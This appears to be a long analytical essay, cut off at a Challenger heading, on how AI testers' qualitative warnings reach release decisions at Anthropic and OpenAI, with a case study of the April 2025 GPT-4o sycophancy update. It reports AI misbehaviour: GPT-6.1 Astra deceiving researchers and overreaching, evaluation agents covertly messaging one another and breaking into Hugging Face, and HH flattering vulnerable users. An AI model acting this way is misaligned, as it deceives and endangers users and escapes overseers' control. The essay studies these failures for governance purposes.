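Even a skilled tester will raise false alarms, especially if her employer blames her for missed faults but not for needless delays. In the study of doctors' gut feelings, only about one alarm in 23 would have caught a serious illness. That rate may be acceptable when a false alarm means another examination and a missed illness could kill a child. An AI company could tolerate a similar rate if each alarm led to a day of extra testing, but probably not if each delayed a launch by a month. Formal metrics also produce false alarms, such as when an automated judge flags harmless answers, but a company can count these errors and adjust the threshold. It could also record each tester's warnings to help it decide how much weight to give the next one.

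Colleagues often share assumptions, so agreement among five testers with the same training is weaker evidence than it appears. A group's standards can also drift, as when engineers came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-ring seals. Metrics also reflect the assumptions of whoever designed them, but some of those assumptions are easier to find. An outsider can read a list of test questions and notice that they are all in English, but can't inspect a tester's taste in the same way.

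Practitioners have interests too. A contractor may want the company to renew her contract, and an employee with shares may want a successful launch. Testers may be quicker to see danger in a new model if they think AI companies are reckless, and slower if they think safety work holds back progress. Even Kahneman and Klein admit that Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident experts fail and that Klein enjoys hearing about failures of bureaucratic decision-making. Metrics are no protection if the people who want to launch can choose the tests, or lower the pass mark after seeing the results. They offer more protection if the company sets both in advance and lets someone with no stake in the launch run the tests.

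Testers may also become attached to a model, like those who told ChatGPT's new voice that they would miss it. A tester who is fond of the old version may think any change is for the worse, and one who enjoys the new version's compliments may not notice that it flatters everyone. Hiding which version is which reduces the effect of loyalty to the old model, but testers can still enjoy being flattered. A test with fixed questions and objectively correct answers avoids both problems, but user ratings from an A/B test don't.

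Formal methods can also make the people who use them careless. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of "automation bias", in which people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. After several launches with good scores and no obvious trouble, a committee may stop reading the transcripts behind the scores.

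## Who decides on a release and what evidence the rules admit

A company's rules largely determine what evidence its committees see. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Neither company lets a tester stop a release because a model seems wrong to her, but the rules differ in how senior the people who receive her concerns would be.

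### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy centres on the Risk Report, in which the company sets out what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The draft and the internal feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for releasing or developing models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board of directors and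 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

The feedback therefore goes to four sets of readers above the people who wrote the draft. If the company passes comments on unedited, the trustees could read a tester's own words instead of a manager's summary. This matters because, as the laser builders found, an intermediary with no hands-on experience can leave out important details. But nobody has to respond to the tester. The drafters may use the feedback to improve the report, and the chief executive and the officer can approve the report over every objection. The board and the Trust normally learn of the approval afterwards.

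The board and the Trust both have to explicitly approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision. This is Anthropic's term for arguing that it can go ahead with a model it has found dangerous because rival models already expose the world to much the same danger. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of the two people who would otherwise have the final say may also decide whether that argument played a "major" role.

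Timing is a bigger problem for a tester. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, but the policy requires the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports. For example, one report might come out in March and the next in September, with a slightly better model planned for release in May. A tester who becomes uneasy in late April could still talk to her manager or to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases, but the policy doesn't require anyone to ask her. She could also report a suspected breach of the policy, but her concern about the model may not involve one.

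Outside reviewers may also be brought in late. Anthropic must commission an external review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer will normally have decided. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but does not yet require it.

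### Who has to prove what

A Risk Report must include evaluations of each model's abilities and behaviour, along with other evidence "as appropriate". That wording allows a company to include an experienced tester's opinion. How much that opinion matters depends partly on what the company is trying to prove.

Anthropic used to specify in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. In October 2024 it dropped this approach, because preset tests could miss new risks, and began asking its staff to make the case that a model was still well short of each danger threshold. This change helps a tester who has doubts but no proof that a model is dangerous. She used to need a bad score, but now she can weaken the case for release by explaining why a reassuring test is misleading.

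Anthropic's specialists already rely on judgement for some of these decisions. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It didn't want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic therefore accepts expert judgement that it cannot reduce to a score, at least from people it has asked to answer a question named in its policy. A tester who raises a question nobody has asked is in a weaker position.

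### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI looks for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It rates an ability "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a new route.

Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report containing the results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret the results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the safeguards they plan to use. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the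 safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the conditions of release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

Experienced testers can therefore contribute at several points. Their remarks could count as noteworthy observations, and the group could consult them in a deep dive. OpenAI also wants the group to reach a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which could include what testers report. But somebody has to put their remarks in the report or decide that a deep dive is worthwhile. If the automated scores are all below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so a tester who has noticed something the tests missed needs to be heard before then.

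OpenAI has committed to recording the reports made to the group, the group's decision and its reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. The record would let someone check later whether the group had considered a tester's point, but the commitment doesn't require the group to explain to the tester why it disagreed.

The group has limited independence. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The framework does allow the board to reverse a decision.

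OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the board's Safety and Security Committee. To get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept the restructuring, the company agreed that this committee of its nonprofit parent could require safety measures, including halting a release. It also agreed that directors of the for-profit company would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, points out that the company has not published the contract that sets out the committee's powers. Outsiders therefore don't know which decisions count as "safety and security".

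OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. It must first establish that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, and remain more protective than the other company. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't make board approval a condition.

### A framework that fell behind

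The Preparedness Framework is supposed to be reviewed at least once a year, and OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level, but did not. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Astra later that month, and Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have set out.

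OpenAI acknowledged in August that the framework was obsolete for systems able to hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practices. It wanted structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that used reinforcement learning. It hoped these documents would eventually amount to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

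OpenAI described its current practice in November. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The reviewers consider both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's post. What employees notice while using a model internally informs the decision to release it to the public. For its most capable models, the company also reviews the alerts its monitoring systems raised during internal use.

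This gives ordinary use a recognised place in the process. But the people using the model have less immediate power than an automated monitor, which stops the training job and calls the security team if it detects that the model has reached the internet. 日本時事新聞 describes no similar power for an employee who thinks a model is behaving strangely. After an incident, any employee may propose that the company disclose it to the public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so.

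OpenAI has also begun bringing outside assessors into the company, in the first phase of its embedded assessments. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. An assessor who sees less than an employee will probably also notice less, however much say the company gives her.

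### A comparison of the rules

Google DeepMind leaves the release decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised, a model that reached one of the company's danger thresholds could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A tester's worry could affect that judgment only if the safety case included it or the committee asked about it. Such committees are common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that companies' policies share. The details vary a good deal, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules show.

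| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Specialists who draft the Risk Report | Staff who report to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after the group's recommendation |
| Where a tester's judgement can enter | Internal feedback on the Risk Report | Noteworthy observations, deep dives and staff use before public release |
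| Whether anyone must answer her | No, but her feedback goes to the board and the Trust | No, but the group records its reasons |
| Whether she can block a release | No | No |
| Who else can block it | The board and the Trust, if the argument about rivals plays a major role | The board or its Safety and Security Committee |

The table covers only the most severe risks, and much of what testers notice is less serious. Anthropic's policy deals with dangers on the scale of "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's thresholds concern severe harm, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, gives as one example an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A chatbot that flatters its users or offers a grieving man stock condolences falls far below both standards, at least judging from one conversation.

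OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track partly by whether it can measure them. This is sensible, since a threshold is useless if nobody can measure it. But it makes the framework least likely to cover faults that a tester can recognise but nobody yet knows how to test for. In April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework and now handles it through other policies and investigations of misuse. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections, but OpenAI thinks it may be better to look for this after release than to test for it beforehand.

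Both companies have other rules for ordinary faults. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. Those documents describe how people should use a model or how it should behave, but they don't give a tester with concerns a way to raise them with the board.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that OpenAI's board committee uses its authority comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that nobody had pushed back. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript and welcomes the evidence, but notes that the public doesn't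 know when the delays happened or why.

Kolter had some interest in showing that his own committee worked, but inventing two delays in court testimony would have been a considerable risk. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release. We learn much less from it about practitioner knowledge, since the committee may have acted on test scores, missing documents or a tester's unexplained worry.

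His remark about asking for information may be the more useful one for a tester. To win a formal delay, she would have to persuade the committee that something was wrong. But if a committee member asks a question that the company can't answer yet, the launch may have to wait until somebody finds out. A vague worry is much better suited to prompting such a question than to winning an argument. The question could be as simple as whether anyone has compared the model's long conversations with the old version's.

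That requires the worry to reach the committee, and events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how it might not. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages through an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. In July, agents from the evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the board committee about the earlier signs.

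Although the company was testing these models rather than releasing them, the committee would face the same difficulty in a release decision. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that it had its own staff. The directors could hardly have asked about a message board they had never heard of. Even the people who found the board did not see its importance, so with a better reporting line the committee might have heard about it without being told that it was serious.

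The committee has since gained an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of humans catastrophically losing control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, another campaign's assessment, his appointment also means that two of the nonprofit's 11 directors don't sit on the for-profit company's board. The other nine have duties to both organisations. A member who understands how models misbehave may ask better questions, but still depends on employees to report what they have seen.

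### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can stop a launch, as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it did badly on the tests. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, cited deception and overreach.

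So the known evidence consists largely of poor test results and a comparison with the model's predecessors. Some of it may also have come from researchers' direct experience with the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes a model that failed to follow instructions in internal testing and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. This could mean that researchers caught it lying as they worked with it, or only that it failed a test of deception. A tester's hunch may also have led somebody to run the tests. Neither point is clear from the public accounts, so the case is weak evidence for or against trusting hunches.

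The comparison with earlier models probably made the decision easier. People can see that a new model is more deceptive than the one it would replace without agreeing on how much deception is acceptable. An experienced tester makes a similar comparison when she says that an update feels worse, and the company could help her by testing both versions on whatever seems to have changed. But if a company compares each model only with the last one, it could accept a slight decline with every release and end up with a model that it would have rejected at the start.

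It is also unclear which rule the model broke. OpenAI does not track deception as a dangerous ability under the Preparedness Framework, but it can cite a lack of deception as evidence that a powerful model won't act on its own to cause severe harm. A deceptive successor to a model with Critical hacking abilities would have undermined that argument. The framework would then have supported holding the model back, but that is an inference from its text, and leadership was free to do so without the framework's support.

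Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but its leaders could have released it unless the board or its committee had intervened. Moving the decision to a regulator would reduce the influence of commercial pressure. It would also move the decision further from the people who use the model every day, so a regulator would need its own way to hear from testers.

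### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Someone must also be responsible for receiving warnings. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that it should have asked. An OpenAI spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

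The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. According to TNW, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects. The two accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, has moved to work on AI that improves itself. There were other leadership changes that month. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that the head of safety was leaving and that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role.

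There is a reasonable case for spreading the work out. Warnings can pile up unread in a central team, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may hear about a problem sooner and get it fixed more easily. But those specialists may find it harder to oppose a launch their colleagues are working towards. A tester might also notice a problem that belongs to none of the three subjects, or to all of them, and under the new arrangement Jain appears to be the first person whose responsibilities cover the whole problem.

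OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, both after the team's reported break-up. The company could therefore still restrain itself when it had measurable evidence of danger, but neither decision shows whether weaker evidence would have been enough.

### What governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model.

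The Act lets each company choose who makes that decision and how much weight to give its testers. Once a company has published its framework, it can face penalties for failing to follow it, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of promising less in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53. The campaigners consider it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the older document commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators in certain circumstances when feasible, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

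OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular laws. Both claims can be true, but the difference between the two documents would matter if the company ignored its Safety Advisory Group, because California may find it harder to enforce a promise made only in the older framework.

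The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks signatories to say who is responsible for overseeing and managing the most serious risks. OpenAI has given the oversight role for Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Before releasing a model, OpenAI must record why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. If it later has good grounds to think the reasoning has failed, it must reassess the risks and update its report on the model as appropriate.

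This could help people who watch a model in use. An operator who sees one of the listed changes can point to the company's own document and doesn't have to argue from scratch that the change is important. It helps much less if she has noticed something the company did not foresee.

Those standards will determine how much auditors can learn about testers' warnings. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. An auditor working on the same terms could confirm that Anthropic had asked for internal feedback and sent it to the board. The company would still pass if nobody had replied to a tester's correct warning about a model, because its policy doesn't require a reply.

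## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Company rules on catastrophic risks have little bearing on a chatbot that flatters people. When OpenAI prepared a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it reviewed the model's general behaviour through a process it later called "less robust and formalized" than its process for the severe risks it tracks. On 2 May, a week after the launch, OpenAI published its account of what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published theirs in the New York Times that November. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem.

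### From HH to the rollback

The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. A handful of candidate versions reached A/B testing. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update and cared about whether users came back. OpenAI had begun tracking in early 2023 how often people used ChatGPT, when some of its researchers didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure of success.

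HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

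OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it. Neither account names the person who gave final approval, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former government technologists, lists that person's identity among its open questions.

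OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the flattery. One mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying reports. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

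By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. According to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that all free users had it back and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day.

### How training produced the flattery

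The teams that work on ChatGPT met on the Monday to find the cause. According to the Times, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI says engineers had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. Together with the other changes, the new signal weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

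Changes that look harmless separately can do this together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering answer 6, while signals based on users' approval score them 5 and 9. If one change moves a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to users' approval, the honest answer still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change of the same size, tested alone, gives the same result. But with both changes, approval has two-fifths of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the primary signal still scores the honest answer higher.

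Not every change in the actual update was a new reward signal. OpenAI found that the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse but had no evidence that it did so in general. It called its whole explanation an "early assessment". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, said that the system prompt used at launch also had unintended effects.

A company can rewrite a system prompt in hours, but OpenAI later acknowledged that this changes a model's answers less than further training does. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

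### Why the formal checks missed it

OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, general usefulness and some aspects of personality, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has asked for nothing forbidden. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

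OpenAI was working on a sycophancy evaluation but hadn't finished it, which is hard to excuse. Its Model Spec already said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", and its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test had a different weakness, because flattery can raise both users' ratings and how often they return. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of models trained to predict human preferences. These models often gave a higher score to a convincing answer that confirmed a user's misconception than to an accurate one that contradicted it.

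People liked HH in the trial but mocked it after the launch, perhaps partly because compliments become tiresome when repeated. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. After the launch, users could also compare conversations and see that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too.

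But the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and most of the others may have kept enjoying the model's compliments. The A/B test may therefore have measured users' preferences quite accurately. OpenAI's mistake was to treat those preferences as evidence that the model was good for users.

### Had the testers named the problem?

OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. By this account, they sensed a fault without identifying it, much as Polanyi would expect. The Times, however, reports that members of Model Behavior could name and describe the fault and had set up a place to discuss it.

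Both accounts could be literally true. Staff might have discussed sycophancy on Slack without anyone recording it as a finding of the hands-on tests, and OpenAI admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give a date for the Slack channel, though they describe it before they discuss the launch decision.

Each side also has a reason to slant its account. A company that ignored a warning looks better if the warning was vague. The employees spoke after the scandal had become associated with the word "sycophancy", so they may have remembered their objections as clearer than they were. Still, three employees described the Slack channel, and its dated messages could easily expose a false account. The Times's version is probably closer to what the team knew.

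If so, the episode is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than OpenAI's account suggests. The team may have felt uneasy before it could say why, but by the time of the decision it could tell colleagues what was wrong. Even the testers who complained only about tone had described part of the problem, since flattery is largely a matter of tone. But the team had no measurement to present alongside the A/B results. In Collins's terms, the team's knowledge was relational, and it may never have reached the people deciding.

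The Model Behavior team therefore needed someone at the decision meeting who had read its messages and could order a quick test. Within a day, staff could have given HH and the previous version the same fifty bad business plans and compared the replies.

### The case for launching

The decision was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. The formal checks were favourable, and by OpenAI's account only some of the expert testers had doubts. Any change of personality will also upset people used to the old one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. If a tester had made the same complaint before that launch and OpenAI had acted on it, the company would have kept the more sycophantic model.

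A rule that let any objection stop an update would block many good ones. If each of ten testers independently had a one-in-ten chance of disliking a good update, at least one would object about 65 per cent of the time. Users would wait longer for real improvements, and a few model designers could impose their taste on hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI could also reverse the update if it went wrong, and did so within days, although this did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

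The public doesn't know how often the testers had said that earlier updates felt off. OpenAI had some reason to discount them if they said it every time and the updates were usually fine, but ignoring them is much harder to defend if they rarely said it.

The A/B test of HH should have counted for very little against the expert testers' complaint that the model validated people too much. A model with that fault would probably do well with users, so the result did not contradict the testers. If they had called HH cold, a trial in which users liked it would have been good evidence against them. A critic quoted in ISPR's *Perils of presence* asked why OpenAI had expert testers at all if it didn't give their expertise more weight than the opinions of the crowd, but the testers' objection could matter here without being given more weight than users' opinions.

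This argument assumes that the decision-makers knew what the complaint was. If they had heard only that the model felt "slightly off", they had less reason to distrust the trial. Their responsibility therefore depends partly on whether they knew what was in the Slack channel.

OpenAI could also have delayed HH briefly to collect examples, instead of launching or abandoning it. A short delay would have done little harm, since the previous version was still working and neither account gives a reason the update had to go out that week.

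### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to the version from late March, known internally as GG. But Altman had written after HH's launch that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt instead.

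The restored model was less flattering than HH, but hundreds of millions of people were again using a model that OpenAI's chief executive had called sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The newspaper describes such conversations throughout the spring and summer, but HH was in full service for only a few days, so it was probably not the model involved in most of them. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway.

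GG also makes the testers' record harder to judge, because neither account mentions anyone objecting to it before its release. Model Behavior may have objected without anyone reporting it, or it may have missed a milder form of the fault it noticed in HH. HH's sycophancy would also have looked smaller in a comparison with GG than in a comparison with an earlier version.

### What OpenAI promised

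OpenAI's most important promise on 2 May was to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the strength of indirect measurements or "qualitative signals", even if the A/B results were good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch.

The company also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and to add sycophancy tests to the release process. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models in an early "alpha" phase and to improve its A/B tests. It said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

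### Which promises it kept

OpenAI built a test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to satisfy the scoring method. The A/B tests, which used real conversations, are therefore better evidence of improvement, though OpenAI reported only the relative fall and not how common sycophancy remained.

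OpenAI has since disclosed less about this measure. Its system cards for GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 include no sycophancy score, and its card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy. The company may still run the test privately.

OpenAI does publish results for emotional reliance and mental health, which were not part of its release process in May 2025. That autumn, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and created new evaluations. By March 2026, it was also using simulated users that hold long conversations with the model and respond to its output. It has also disclosed setbacks even for fairly small updates, as it said it would.

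The promise to block launches is harder to assess, because in several cases OpenAI found a warning sign and launched anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. Early measurements from real use also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. The new model was still better than the August version, and OpenAI said it would investigate further.

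GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor in tests on self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI had seen no increase in bad responses on self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Five months later, OpenAI's test results again conflicted with its online trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new model did worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations, by a statistically significant margin. The share of replies that broke the company's policy rose from 3.3 per cent in the June version of the previous model to 9.9 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol, though the previous model's May version had reached 14.8 per cent. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI again cited reassuring results from online trials,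 launched the model and promised to investigate why the results differed.

In these launches, as in April 2025, favourable results from real users outweighed a warning from another source. The online trials are now much more relevant, however, because they look for harmful replies as well as replies users like. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that harmful replies are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the measurements have wide margins of error. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, a trial of 50,000 conversations would contain about five bad ones on average. If the new model raised the true rate by half, the average would be seven or eight, and chance could easily hide that difference.

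All these warnings included numbers, so they don't show whether OpenAI keeps its promise to act on qualitative signals. The closest public example of it doing so is its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, but that decision also seems to have rested largely on test results. OpenAI has not publicly described a case in which testers' impressions alone stopped the release of a model that users liked. Such cases may exist, since a company has little reason to announce an update it never released.

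### Changes inside the company

In August 2025 OpenAI moved Model Behavior, the team of about 14 researchers that had objected to HH, into Post Training, the larger group that improves models after their initial training. The team's founding leader, Joanne Jang, left to start another project within the company, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News. The researchers may now be able to correct a model's tone earlier, while colleagues are still training it, but they also report to the head of the group whose work they may need to criticise.

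Commercial pressure has continued as well. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by year-end. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had done very well, so a tester who objected to a similar model that autumn would have been arguing against a company-wide target.

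More of the internal record may come out. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that in June 2026, 42 American states subpoenaed OpenAI for information about ChatGPT's sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. If the records OpenAI hands over include the Slack messages about HH, investigators could establish what the testers wrote before the launch and who read it.

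## How warnings lost force before Challenger and Columbia

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet trace the testers' objection to HH from the Slack channel to the launch decision. Investigators traced similar objections made before two American space shuttle accidents, questioning the people involved and publishing their charts and emails. Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Both times, engineers had feared a disaster but could not prove it would happen.

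### The night before Challenger

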